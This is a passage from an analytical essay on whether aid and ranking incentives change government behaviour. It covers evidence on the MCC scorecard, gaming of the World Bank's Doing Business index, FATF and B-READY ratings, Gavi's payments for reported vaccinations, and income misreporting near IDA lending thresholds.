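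Johnson and Zajonc returned to the question with Gene Goldstein-Plesser, using data up to 2012, under a contract from the USAID Office of Inspector General, which audits MCC. The office's report, *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2014), found that candidate countries improved by about 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) more than middle-income countries after 2004. Most of that difference disappeared once the economists allowed for the two groups' different rates of reform before 2004. The remaining difference was positive on average but too small to distinguish from chance, and some individual indicators moved the wrong way.

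The results don't rule out a useful effect either. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data by the usual standard, included both zero and effects as large as 0.25 standard deviations. The interval is wide partly because the baseline trend was estimated from only four noisy years.

In 2013, Aune and others at the University of Wisconsin-Madison made 645 comparisons. They looked separately at countries close to eligibility, countries that had passed the corruption indicator, countries in MCC's smaller "threshold" programmes for those that narrowly missed eligibility, countries with middling government spending, and countries that people had already named as examples of the MCC effect. The statistically significant results split roughly evenly between positive and negative.

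This is about what chance would produce. With no real effect, 645 comparisons at the conventional 5 percent level should give around 32 "significant" results, half in each direction, though the number could differ a good deal because the comparisons overlap. A widespread MCC effect should have produced more positive results than negative ones. The result is especially awkward for MCC because the search included the supposed success stories.

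The most favourable statistical study is by Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2011), who looked only at the corruption indicator. They compared countries that were failing it but within reach of a pass with countries that had already passed and countries that had almost no chance. The countries within reach improved more, but the effect weakened after MCC's early years. Governments that were far behind did not respond, and those that had passed did not try to improve further.

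The cost model predicts this pattern. But Öhler and his colleagues measured only changes in the corruption score, which can rise because officials take fewer bribes or because outside assessors have noticed a government's anti-corruption campaign.

### Countries just above and just below the pass mark

Countries within reach of a pass may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to MCC. Regression discontinuity, the second method in the 2014 study, reduces this problem by comparing countries just below the pass mark with those just above it. A country just below the median is probably much like one just above, except that the country below has a stronger reason to improve.

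For each indicator and year, the economists recorded how far each country was from the pass mark and how much it improved over the next three years. They then fitted a curve to the data on each side of the mark. If the MCC effect exists, countries just below the mark should improve faster than countries just above it, so the curve should drop suddenly at the mark.

For all indicators together, the drop was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.19 to 0.21. The estimate is nearly zero, but the interval includes effects large enough to matter. If reform rates follow a bell curve, an extra 0.2 standard deviations would take a typical country from reforming faster than half of its peers to faster than about 58 percent of them. The intervals for single indicators were wider, and many included effects of 0.5 standard deviations.

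Only two indicators gave significant results. Countries just short of the pass mark on inflation reduced it faster. Countries just short of the mark on government effectiveness improved more slowly, the opposite of what MCC would hope. With about twenty indicators, one result is likely to be significant by chance, so both findings are weak evidence. A real effect on inflation is still plausible, because the current rules set a fixed limit, so a government knows exactly what it has to reach, and a central bank can influence inflation within three years.

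This design is the cleanest of them, but it measures only how much more effort countries just below the threshold make than countries just above it. Countries just above the threshold also have a reason to keep improving, because their peers can overtake them next year. If MCC pushed both groups equally hard, the curve would show no drop at the threshold, even though MCC had changed policy.

The method also treats each indicator as if passing it mattered, when often it doesn't. A government that has passed 15 of 20 indicators gains little by passing another, while one with nine passes badly needs a tenth. Suppose one near-miss in five is decisive, and governments respond to those with an extra 0.5 standard deviations of reform and ignore the rest. The average effect would be 0.1 standard deviations, well inside the margin of error.

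### What officials say

In a study published in 2013, Bradley Parks and Zachary Rice of the College of William and Mary surveyed more than 600 policymakers and practitioners, including heads of government and ministers, in 100 low- and lower-middle-income countries. Respondents put MCC's eligibility criteria among the three most influential outside assessments of their governments, along with the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals and the World Bank's Doing Business indicators, which scored business regulation. The influence of MCC's criteria was strongest on corruption and fiscal policy and weaker on political rights and civil liberties.

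Parks also used archival records to build a database of reforms that governments made in response to MCC. He and Davis later identified a response in 45 of 118 countries. A 2015 survey by AidData, a research group at William and Mary, cast more doubt on the scorecard's influence.

An official who hopes for an American grant has no reason to tell a survey researcher that the scorecard is irrelevant. Officials in countries that already worked with MCC were among those who reported being influenced, and they are also the most likely to be polite about it. A place in the top three is only relative to other outside assessments, so MCC could rank third even if all of them hardly matter next to elections, budgets and the price of oil.

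The surveys are still useful evidence. Parks and Rice found that the scorecard's influence varied by country, period and policy area, and answers meant only to flatter the program would have been more uniform. The archival work also doesn't depend on what officials are willing to say in a questionnaire.

### Why both findings can be true

Some arithmetic helps. Take the 45 responding countries out of 118, and suppose that each of them raised two of its 20 indicators by a full standard deviation, which would be an impressive reform. Spread over all countries and all indicators, the average improvement is

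$$\frac{45}{118} \times \frac{2}{20} \times 1 \approx 0.04$$

standard deviations. The pooled estimates in the 2014 study can't distinguish 0.04 from zero. The invented part of this calculation is the size and number of the improvements, and larger or more numerous ones would be easier to see. But it shows that more than a third of governments could have responded strongly to MCC without the statistics picking it up.

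In its covering letter, the USAID Office of Inspector General also accepted that the effect occurs in particular cases, but concluded that it is too small or too rare for these methods to measure. The economists wrote that the best evidence for the effect was still qualitative.

The corruption indicator fits this explanation fairly well. While it was compulsory, a country that failed it failed the whole scorecard, whatever else it had passed. Öhler and his colleagues found an effect on corruption, and the surveyed officials named it as one of the areas where the scorecard had the most influence. The 2014 threshold analysis neither confirms nor contradicts the explanation, because corruption was not one of its two significant results but its estimates for single indicators were imprecise. If governments responded because the indicator was compulsory, MCC's decision to end that requirement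 in fiscal 2026 removed the incentive where the evidence of an effect was strongest.

Timing and uncertainty would weaken the incentive in any case. *Honduras y la MCC* notes that much of the data on the fiscal 2027 scorecard comes from 2025 or earlier, so Honduras's new government is largely judged on its predecessor's record. A president who starts a painful reform today may leave the credit and the grant to an opponent. With only one new compact country in a year, even a government that passes can't count on a grant.

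A less charitable explanation is that MCC has had almost no effect and officials like to say otherwise. The statistics are compatible with that too. They do exclude, with reasonable confidence, a large effect across most candidate countries and most indicators.

### Sierra Leone, Niger and Liberia

Proof that governments responded to the scorecard would not show whether anyone's life got better. The 2014 study tested for faster growth in income per person, MCC's ultimate goal, and found no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out any plausible change in growth. The evidence on whether conditions changed is therefore almost entirely case histories, which come mostly from MCC and the governments concerned.

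Sierra Leone passed only six indicators in fiscal 2005. According to MCC, its government then worked for years to improve its scores. It gave its anti-corruption agency wider powers and more money, raised health spending, vaccinated more people, cut tariffs and widened access to credit. Sierra Leone passed the scorecard in fiscal 2013.

These are different kinds of change. A tariff cut is a policy change, and an indicator that measures tariffs records it directly. A rise in vaccinations is a change in conditions, and would be valuable even without a scorecard. Giving an anti-corruption agency more money shows only that the government responded. In fiscal 2014 Sierra Leone failed the corruption indicator, which was then still compulsory. That doesn't prove that corruption had got worse, because under the median rule a country can fail when other poor countries improve, and they may have done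 so.

Niger's government set up a committee to work with MCC on the country's policies and data quality. MCC credits the committee with helping to promote environmental protection and progress on gender equality. Niger passed the scorecard in fiscal 2012, and MCC invited it to propose a compact. The work on data is hard to classify. If a ministry has been underreporting vaccinations, better records raise the score without protecting any more children, but they also make the score more accurate.

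Niger's improvement also did not guarantee its future eligibility. It is now one of the 13 countries that US law excludes, in its case because of a military coup. Sierra Leone is still a candidate.

Liberia is the clearest recent example of a government organising itself around the scorecard. Its finance ministry's MCC Eligibility Office held a four-day retreat in October 2026 on the path "from Scorecard to MCC Compact Eligibility", according to AllAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). The country completed its first compact, worth $257 million, in 2021, and in December 2024 MCC's board chose it to develop a second. MCC (2024) gave progress on the scorecard as one of the reasons.

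News reports from November 2026 make Liberia's current performance unclear. AllAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026), dated 10 November, presents a pass on 12 of 22 indicators as a new result. This result is from the fiscal 2026 scorecard, which Liberia's Ministry of Finance and Development Planning announced on 12 November 2025 in *Congratulations to President Boakai and the Government and People of Liberia* (2025). The individual percentages match those in AllAfrica's report on the original release, *Liberia Records Improved Performance On MCC FY2026 Scorecard*. The mix-up may have occurred because US fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

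Liberia's fiscal 2027 scorecard is dated 5 November 2026. The Liberia Institute for Strategic Studies and Development, a civil-society group, reads it as showing 11 passes, exactly the minimum. The Rio Times, whose article came from an automated AI newsroom, did not check that count against MCC's scorecard. The group also says that Liberia's "overall score" fell from 54 to 50 percent, but this only restates the drop from 12 passes out of 22 (54.5 percent) to 11 (50 percent).

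Earlier counts come from Liberian Observer's *MCC Scorecard* and from an opinion article, AllAfrica's *Liberia's MCC Scorecards Tell a Harder Story Than the Politics*.

| Fiscal year | Indicators Liberia passed | Minimum | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | 10 of 20 each year | 10 | Liberian Observer |
| 2021 | 9 of 20 | 10 | Liberian Observer |
| 2024 | 14 of 20 | 10 | AllAfrica |
| 2025 | 11 of 20 | 10 | AllAfrica |
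| 2026 | 12 of 22 | 11 | Liberia's Ministry of Finance and Development Planning |
| 2027 | 11 of 22, by a Liberian group's count | 11 | The Rio Times |

In December 2024, MCC spoke of progress in Liberia, but whether that was right depends on the starting point. Liberia passed two more indicators than in fiscal 2021 but three fewer than the year before.

Liberia's apparent gain from 11 passes in fiscal 2025 to 12 in fiscal 2026 is doubtful as well. It passed two of the indicators introduced that year, International Market Access and Market Competitiveness, and would have had 10 passes without them. MCC also dropped or replaced some older measures, which may have lost Liberia some passes, so the two years are not really comparable. But a finance minister could truthfully announce the increase even if his government had not improved anything.

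The indicators Liberia failed are more informative than the number it passed. It failed the same four in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026: natural resource protection, child health, girls' completion of primary school and government effectiveness. In fiscal 2026 it ranked at the 25th percentile of its income group on girls' schooling and the 36th on child health. A country can improve on these measures and still fall behind its peers, so Liberian children may have been better off despite the low ranks. The ranks do show that Liberia could qualify for a compact, and remain in line for one, without reaching its group's median on child health or girls' schooling.

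## Reforms on paper and what happened in practice

MCC has also scored countries on figures from Doing Business, the annual World Bank index that officials in Parks and Rice's survey named alongside MCC's own criteria. Unlike most of MCC's scorecard, some Doing Business figures can be checked against firms' experience, because the World Bank separately asked firms how long the same procedures had taken them.

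The World Bank dropped its Doing Business index in 2021 after an investigation found that senior officials had pressed staff to alter data, according to Mint's *Ease of doing business* (2026). The index would have had another weakness even if nobody had altered the data.

### How a law became a rank

Doing Business grew from 5 indicators for 133 countries to 12 indicators for 190, ten of which counted toward the overall ranking, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, an assessment by the World Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group.

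World Bank staff based the start-up indicator on an imaginary firm rather than timing real ones. They described a domestically owned limited liability company with 10 to 50 employees in the country's largest business city, then asked local lawyers, accountants and officials which procedures the law required of it, how many days each took and what each cost. Using the same company everywhere made countries comparable, since real firms differ in size, industry and connections. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Doing business in a deals world*, describe the result as an estimate of what would happen if officials applied the rules as written. The estimate matches firms' experience only if firms follow the rules and agencies carry out the required checks.

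In later editions the World Bank turned each answer into a score from 0 to 100. For the time needed to start a business, 100 days or more scored 0 and half a day scored 100:

$$\text{time score} = 100 \times \frac{100 - \text{days}}{100 - 0.5}$$

Time made up a quarter of the start-up score, and the start-up score made up a tenth of the overall score. A government that cut the legal time for registering a company from 27 days to 1, as India's did, would raise its time score from 73.4 to 99.5. This would add about 6.5 points to its start-up score and 0.65 to its overall score.

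Some changes earned more points for less work. Many countries required founders to deposit a minimum amount of capital, and a requirement of four times the average annual income scored 0. Abolishing that requirement raised the component to 100 and the overall score by 2.5 points, nearly four times as much as the faster registration. It might take only one amendment to company law. According to a critical column on Thought Leader, the World Bank provided an online "reform simulator" that showed each country which changes would improve its rank.

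Whether such an amendment counts as gaming depends on what the index was supposed to measure. The World Bank presented it as a guide to the legal framework for small and medium-sized firms, and by that standard a change in the law is a real improvement. Politicians and investors usually took its best-known name, "Ease of Doing Business", literally, in which case a shorter legal procedure is an improvement only if firms get through it sooner.

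### What firms reported

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2010), in *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, compared the Doing Business index with the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, in which managers report their own experience. Across more than 100 countries, they compared three procedures that appear in both sources: getting an operating licence, getting a construction permit and importing goods.

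Firms usually reported far less time than the law seemed to require. According to Doing Business, a construction permit took 210 days in the median country, while firms reported an average of 59. In Ecuador, starting a business officially took 65 days, but among 265 firms that had obtained an operating licence, the wait was one day at the 10th percentile and 60 days at the 90th.

The differences between countries are harder to explain away. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett compared places where a construction permit legally took 77 days with places where it took 601. A firm at the 25th percentile of waiting times, which gets its permit quickly, waited only 2.7 days longer where the legal time was longer. A firm at the 90th percentile waited 130 days longer, but beyond the lower part of the range, additional legal days made no visible difference to its wait.

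The most important result for a government trying to improve its rank is that a cut in the legal time for a permit did not predict whether firms waited less. In countries with more than one Enterprise Survey, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found little association between changes in the official number of days and changes in the number that firms reported. When the official number fell, the reported number was as likely to rise as to fall.

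The comparison has some weak points. Firms that gave up on a permit have no waiting time to report, which makes the survey figures look better than they should. Getting an operating licence is not quite the same as starting a company. The hypothetical firm's building project may also have been larger than most real ones, and new rules take time to reach the officials who apply them. These problems could account for much of the gap in levels, but they explain less convincingly why the two measures failed to move together across three different procedures.

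The published version, *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015), argues that strict regulations in a weak state create room for "deals" instead of rules that everyone follows. A firm with the right connections gets its permit in a day, while others wait months. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found the same pattern in Africa, where the Doing Business figures were virtually uncorrelated with firms' survey answers. Treatment varied more between firms in the same country than average treatment varied between countries. Unpredictable treatment was also more strongly associated with slower employment growth than the average delay was.

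If this is right, shortening the legal procedure may change nothing for a firm that was already bypassing it. In the African data, though, the gap between law and practice is wider where the formal burden is heavier, and firms that avoid the official costs still pay to avoid them. A lighter procedure might therefore reduce what an official can charge for a favour, but that benefit would not appear in the index or in answers to a question about waiting times.

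### Why governments chased the rank

The World Bank published its Doing Business ranking every year from 2006, and many governments reorganised themselves around it even though it had no threshold and came with no money. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) studies how this happened.

One study collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials on the World Bank's Doing Business index. The stories covered 26 countries, and in half of them officials had publicly committed to a target rank. An Indonesian minister said a "ministerial regulation was made to respond to a survey by the World Bank". In May 2012, Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia should rise from 120th place to 50th in 2015 and 20th in 2018. It ranked 28th in the index's last edition. Politicians had thus set their own thresholds, and missing them would be embarrassing.

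More than 50 countries had a reform committee that used the Doing Business data. From 2007 to 2014, those countries made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. Countries with committees also rose about 1.03 places for each reform, against 0.55 elsewhere. Doshi and colleagues take this as evidence that committees picked reforms for their effect on the rank. Committees may also have been better at making sure the World Bank heard about each reform. Nobody recorded when the committees began, so some may have been formed after a country's rise and not have caused it.

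The evidence that the ranking sped up reform worldwide is weaker. Doshi and colleagues looked for a break in 2006 in four start-up measures. After allowing for the existing downward trend, they found a break in two of them, with roughly 2 percent fewer procedures and 5 percent lower costs than the trend implied. Neither result is statistically significant at the conventional 5 percent level. The World Bank had been publishing the data for several years before it published ranks, which would make any break harder to detect.

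Governments said they wanted to attract investors, and Doshi and colleagues tested whether investors cared about a country's rank. They asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed country with India's growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Those who also read that the country ranked 30th answered about 1.1 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those who read that it ranked 130th. People who saw no rank answered much like those who saw the good one, so a bad rank apparently hurt a country, with little detectable benefit from a good one. Real investors have much more information than the participants did, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller.

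#### India's climb

Narendra Modi campaigned on India's poor rank in the World Bank's Doing Business report before he became prime minister in 2014. He then promised to raise it from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the industry department published 46 proposals that followed the report's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government put licence applications online, simplified trade documents and cut the time for registering a business. Officials also lobbied the Doing Business team for better scores. India rose 30 places in one year and finished 63rd in the last edition.

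Not all of this was gaming. The World Bank's experts answered questions about only Mumbai and Delhi, but Modi's government scored every state on a 98-point action plan and published the results. A simpler licence in Jharkhand could not raise India's rank, so a government that cared only about the rank would not have bothered with it. Doshi and colleagues think that Modi would have been a reformer without the index and that it mainly influenced which reforms he chose.

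The reforms that needed only new forms and regulations went furthest. Mint reports that an Indian company can now register, enrol for tax and be ready to bank within a week through one digital filing. The courts, however, have 50 million pending cases, about 80 percent more than a decade ago, although Parliament passed a law in 2015 to get commercial judgments within a year. India still ranked 163rd on enforcing contracts in the last Doing Business edition, which estimated that it took 1,445 days. Clearing a backlog of cases is harder than abolishing a form because it takes judges, staff and years of work.

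### The case for the index

Governments did make many legal changes. In 2002 only 13 percent of countries required fewer than six procedures to start a business, and by 2014 half of them did, according to Doshi and colleagues. Some licensing reforms also had effects in practice. When the municipality of Lima, Peru, streamlined its licences, the median time to get one fell from 40 days to 16, and the number of newly licensed firms rose more than fourfold within a year. Most of the additional licences went to businesses that had previously operated informally, rather than to new ones.

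A ranking can also help reformers. A minister who wants to remove a permit usually faces opposition from the agency that collects fees, and sometimes bribes, for issuing it. An embarrassingly low World Bank ranking gives the minister an argument that voters and journalists understand.

The Independent Evaluation Group found support for part of this defence, since some countries that began with changes aimed at the index went on to broader reforms. But it also found that movements in the index were not consistently related to outcomes, so a country's rise in rank did not show whether anything useful would follow.

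### Copying the form of a good institution

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call one common result "isomorphic mimicry". The term draws on the sociological idea that organisations grow alike because they copy whatever looks legitimate, and on mimicry in biology. The scarlet kingsnake, for example, has no venom, but predators leave it alone because it resembles the venomous coral snake. Similarly, a government can adopt the laws, agencies and organisation charts of a well-run state without being able to do what those institutions do elsewhere.

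A government can gain from appearing to reform when outsiders can't easily observe its performance. A donor can confirm in a morning that a country has a procurement law, but finding out whether officials follow it takes an investigation. If funding depends on having the law, the government can qualify just by passing one. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, as with the founding of a useless agency, and the donor's own staff may have recommended the law.

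Institutions copied from elsewhere can be useful. Even the anti-corruption agencies that work probably had little to show in their first year. Copying becomes a problem when opening an agency earns the full reward and nobody later checks whether the agency works.

*Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (2017), by Mark Buntaine, Bradley Parks and Benjamin Buch, makes the related argument that when finance depends on meeting targets, governments favour "shallow" ones that concern an organisation's form, such as creating a unit or adopting a plan. These targets are easy to verify and safe to promise, but they seldom address the reason the institution performs badly. The argument was supported by data from World Bank projects meant to strengthen environmental institutions, which lenders and governments usually judge by targets agreed in advance.

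Their study identifies the problem at an earlier stage than the firm surveys do, when the indicators are chosen. The World Bank chose the Doing Business indicators and governments worked out how to score well on them, whereas governments in these projects could steer towards indicators they were already likely to meet. A lender that then counts completed targets will report a good success rate even if the environment ministry is no better at stopping pollution.

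### Rating laws and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, gives each country two sets of ratings. Assessors rate what FATF calls technical compliance by comparing the country's laws and powers with 40 recommendations. They also rate effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering and confiscate criminals' assets. To judge effectiveness, they visit the country, interview officials and banks, and ask for case files and statistics.

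In a 2022 review, FATF reported that countries had satisfactorily implemented 76 percent of its standards in law, up from 36 percent in 2012. Yet 97 percent of the 120 jurisdictions assessed had only low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. About half had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, and about one in ten achieved adequate results.

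This gap looks like widespread mimicry, though some of it is probably delay. A parliament can pass a money-laundering act in months, while a complex prosecution takes years and needs trained investigators. The ratings also use different scales, and assessors may be stricter about results than about laws. Even so, the gap shows that a regulator who looked only at statutes would be badly misled about enforcement.

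A poor result can put a country on FATF's "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. In the round of assessments that began in 2013, a country could face the review that leads to listing if it received 20 or more failing grades on the 40 recommendations, or "low" ratings on six or more of the 11 outcomes. A government with excellent laws but no enforcement could therefore still face review. Anyone designing a scheme to certify countries for access to AI chips would face the same choice between rating export laws and rating their enforcement.

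Listing appears to be costly. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries to estimate that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after a country joined the grey list. Listed countries often have other problems that put investors off. Kida and Paetzold tried to allow for these, but their figure is better read as a sign of a substantial cost than as a precise measurement. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing in the way that FATF wanted, though governments find it easier to change the law than to put it into practice.

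To leave the list, a country has to complete an action plan, and FATF sends a team to check. Pakistan, which was on the list from 2018 to 2022, had to complete 34 items. Some required it to show that it was prosecuting and punishing people who financed terrorism, which it could not do just by passing a new law. Governments can still respond badly to such pressure, for example by prosecuting easy targets or harassing charities in the name of fighting terrorist finance. Effectiveness ratings make gaming harder, but they depend on the assessors' judgement, which gives a government a reason to argue with the assessors.

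### How B-READY measures practice

The World Bank rebuilt its business index along similar lines, launching the replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), in 2024 with 50 economies. Lawder, in *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, reported that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore took the top spots in its three categories. B-READY publishes results for those categories and ten topics separately, without an overall rank, so governments can no longer set targets such as reaching 50th place.

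The latest edition, the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025), covers 101 economies and draws on almost 5,000 local experts and 58,000 firms. The Regulatory Framework score rates the rules as written, much as Doing Business did. The Public Services score rates what governments provide to help firms comply, such as online permit systems and digital tax platforms. The Operational Efficiency score measures what firms go through, including how long an electricity connection takes. For a company looking for premises, it measures the actual time and cost of getting a permit or registering property, according to a World Bank blog post.

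| B-READY 2025 score | Average (out of 100) | Highest | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Framework | 66.3 | Czechia, 80.7 | 36.0 |
| Public Services | 54.0 | South Korea, 80.2 | 15.5 |
| Operational Efficiency | 60.0 | Singapore, 79.3 | 35.5 |

The World Bank's scores are 66 for rules and 60 for operational efficiency, and it calls the six-point difference an "efficiency gap". That conclusion is shaky because the scores have no common unit. Each depends on what the World Bank decided should count as 100 on that scale, and a different choice could shrink the gap or reverse it.

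Comparing groups of countries avoids some of this difficulty. The economies with the oldest populations average 74 for rules and 67 for public services. Those with the youngest populations, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa, average 58 and 38. The younger group is therefore 16 points behind on writing rules and 29 points behind on providing services.

The Philippines ranks in the top quarter of countries for its rules, around the middle for public services and in the bottom fifth for efficiency, according to a Liveable Cities column in the Inquirer (2026). In Doing Business, the country rose from 148th of 183 in 2011, when a national council began to track the index, to 95th of 190 in the last edition. The new scores suggest that firms still face plenty of red tape, even though a Philippine president could have presented that rise as proof that there was less of it.

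Comparisons between editions need more caution. Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that North Macedonia's score for rules improved while its operational efficiency got worse, the pattern one would expect from the firm surveys. But the World Bank warns that scores may also change because it has refined its methods or collected more data.

B-READY should be harder to game than its predecessor. To get a better efficiency score, a government has to change the experience of hundreds of firms or persuade them to misreport it, and both are harder than amending a statute. Governments can still use the old tactics to raise the rules score, but anyone can now compare it with the other two scores.

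The firm surveys are slow, however. According to a World Bank blog post of October 2026, their first complete global cycle covered 164 economies and ran from 2023 to 2026, so some answers may be about three years old by the time the next round replaces them. The World Bank has promised the next edition, with all 164 economies, by the end of 2026, and it is due to include India's first scores.

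## False reports and pressure on those who compile the scores

When a government amends its company law to climb the Doing Business ranking, the index correctly records a real change in the law. A government that supplies its own figures can raise its score without any such change by reporting false ones. If someone else compiles the figures, the government can complain to the compiler's superiors.

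### Paying for vaccinated children

Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccine (DTP3). The scheme, called Immunisation Services Support, dates from 2000. It had no pass mark, so governments earned the same $20 for every additional child they reported. Gavi relied on administrative data, the totals that governments compile from their own health records. Gavi later explained that its board chose these figures because they arrive quickly and because it wanted to strengthen governments' record-keeping rather than set up a parallel system.

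*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared official immunisation coverage with household surveys in 193 countries. In the 51 countries that received Gavi's payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional children immunised. The surveys supported only 7.4 million, a little over half, with an uncertainty interval from 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid out $290 million but would have owed about $150 million based on the survey figures.

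Niger and Mali reported childhood immunization coverage of almost 100 percent when surveys put it closer to 50, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). Stephen Lim said there that his team didn't know exactly why the figures differed. Clinics might have kept poor records, or health workers might have felt pressure to meet their supervisors' targets.

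The best evidence that the money mattered is the timing. Lim and colleagues found that the gap between official and survey coverage was significantly larger when a country was in the scheme, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and for changes common to all of them.

Gavi objected that household surveys tend to give low figures, perhaps because they depend on mothers remembering their children's vaccinations. But forgetting is unlikely to explain this result. If the mothers of one vaccinated child in ten forgot the third dose every year, the surveys would understate the increase by about a tenth. Nearly half would have to forget for the surveys to show an increase of 7.4 million instead of 13.9 million.

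A critique from the Center for Global Development raised a better objection. Eight of the 51 countries reported fewer additional children than the surveys found, which officials seeking more money would not do. This suggests that much of the discrepancy was error. But 39 countries overreported, which brought in more money, and careless record-keeping alone should produce mistakes in both directions about equally often.

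Sandefur and Glassman (2014) returned to the question with African data in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*. They estimate that the payments led 41 African countries to overstate DTP3 coverage by 5 percent, as they explain in the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. That is far too small to explain the gap in Niger or Mali, unless those governments responded much more strongly than average. But a 5 percent overstatement is still large when the payment depends on growth in coverage. Suppose true coverage rises from 65 to 69 percent, and a government that used to report accurately now overstates it by 5 percent. It will report about 72.5 percent, a gain of 7.5 points, which is almost twice the true gain of 4.

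The people who falsify a number may also rank far below the ministers who sign the form. Sandefur and Glassman found a similar pattern in primary schools after several African governments replaced parents' fees with a grant for each enrolled pupil. Official enrolment exceeded survey estimates by 2.4 percentage points before the change, and the gap then grew by roughly 10 points. They think schools misled governments about enrolment, whereas governments themselves misled Gavi about vaccination. A donor that punishes the finance ministry for a false figure may therefore be punishing officials who believed it.

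#### Gavi's reply and the checks it added

Gavi suspended the payments while outside experts reviewed the data. It pointed out that nobody had found any misuse of the money, and it disputed the size of the overpayment. Its *Immunisation services support (ISS) update* put the possible excess at $30–40 million, in eight countries. Gavi said Lim's team had counted two countries that never received a reward and had mixed start-up grants with payments for results.

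Those are fair criticisms of the $140 million difference. At $20 each, the reported children would have earned only $278 million, less than the $290 million that Lim and colleagues compared with the survey figure. But Gavi got its own lower estimate by comparing governments' figures with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, which are based partly on what governments report. A false report can therefore raise the estimate used to check it and hide some of the error, so Gavi's figure is probably too low.

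The expert team recommended keeping the scheme but calculating rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates. It also wanted part of each reward to depend on the proportion of children vaccinated, since a country with a growing population can vaccinate more children every year without reaching a larger share of them. In March 2009 Gavi resumed payments to all but seven countries, according to its *Update immunisation services support (ISS)*.

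The alliance later made better data a condition of support. The requirements listed in *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions* include annual desk reviews, regular surveys and a plan for improving the data. Applicants must also have done a nationally representative coverage survey in the previous five years, according to *Implementing WHO guidance on conducting and analysing vaccination coverage cluster surveys*.

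These checks have not made the official figures accurate. In 2011–2015, official vaccination coverage still differed from survey estimates by more than 10 percent in 32 of the 73 countries eligible for Gavi's support. The Center for Global Development found that countries, especially the poorest, had become more over-optimistic about their vaccination rates over the past few decades. The old payment can't fully explain this, because *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) already described it as defunct.

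Children did benefit from Gavi's work as a whole. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys to avoid misreporting and estimated that Gavi's support raised vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis by about 8 percentage points in eligible countries, with an interval of 2.5 to 14 points. Because the estimate covers all of Gavi's support, it doesn't show that paying per reported child was a good idea. It does mean that a country can file a false report and make a real improvement in the same year.

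### National income near the lending threshold

The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that lends to poor countries on very easy terms. Eligibility depends partly on national income per person, which makes it a maximum-score gate. This gives some governments a reason to look poorer, although governments usually want to look richer.

Countries have a strong incentive to stay below the threshold. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) found that aid as a share of national income falls by about 59 percent on average after a country crosses it, because other donors tend to cut their aid too. A single low figure does little to preserve access, however. The World Bank resets the threshold every year, and a country normally loses access only after three consecutive years above it, according to LISER's *The Double-Edged Effects of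 IDA Aid on Conflict and Governance* (2025). The Bank can also exclude a poor country that it thinks can borrow on ordinary terms, and it exempts some small states.

If governments understated incomes to stay eligible, reported incomes should bunch just below the threshold. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for this bunching in two versions of the same statistics. Statistical offices often revise national income for years after first publishing it, and the World Bank's online database contains the heavily revised figures, so the economists also collected earlier figures from back issues of a printed World Bank atlas.

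The early figures showed a pattern consistent with manipulation, but only among countries that depended heavily on aid. The revised figures showed no such pattern, as one would expect if governments understated income when lending depended on it and statisticians corrected it later. It is not obvious why honest early mistakes would favour the poor side of a lending threshold, and even less obvious why they would do so only in countries that need the aid. The finding held across various statistical models but was somewhat sensitive to dropping individual countries from the sample, so a few governments may account for most of it.

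A World Bank working paper, *Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations* (2014), also tested for bunching just below the threshold and found no evidence of it. Both results could be right if the manipulation exists only in first releases, as Kerner and colleagues suggest, but they could also mean there was little manipulation to find.

Satellites record how brightly a country is lit at night, and light generally increases with economic activity. Luis Martinez's draft paper *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017) found that the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in official GDP in more authoritarian countries. The published version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. An autocracy whose economy grew by 3 percent would therefore report growth of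 about 4 percent.

In the draft, this exaggeration was greater after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid, perhaps because its dictator no longer had to look poor to donors. That is consistent with aid thresholds holding down reported income, but the evidence is indirect because Martinez compared degrees of exaggeration. A government that exaggerates less while it is eligible is not necessarily reporting an income below the true one.

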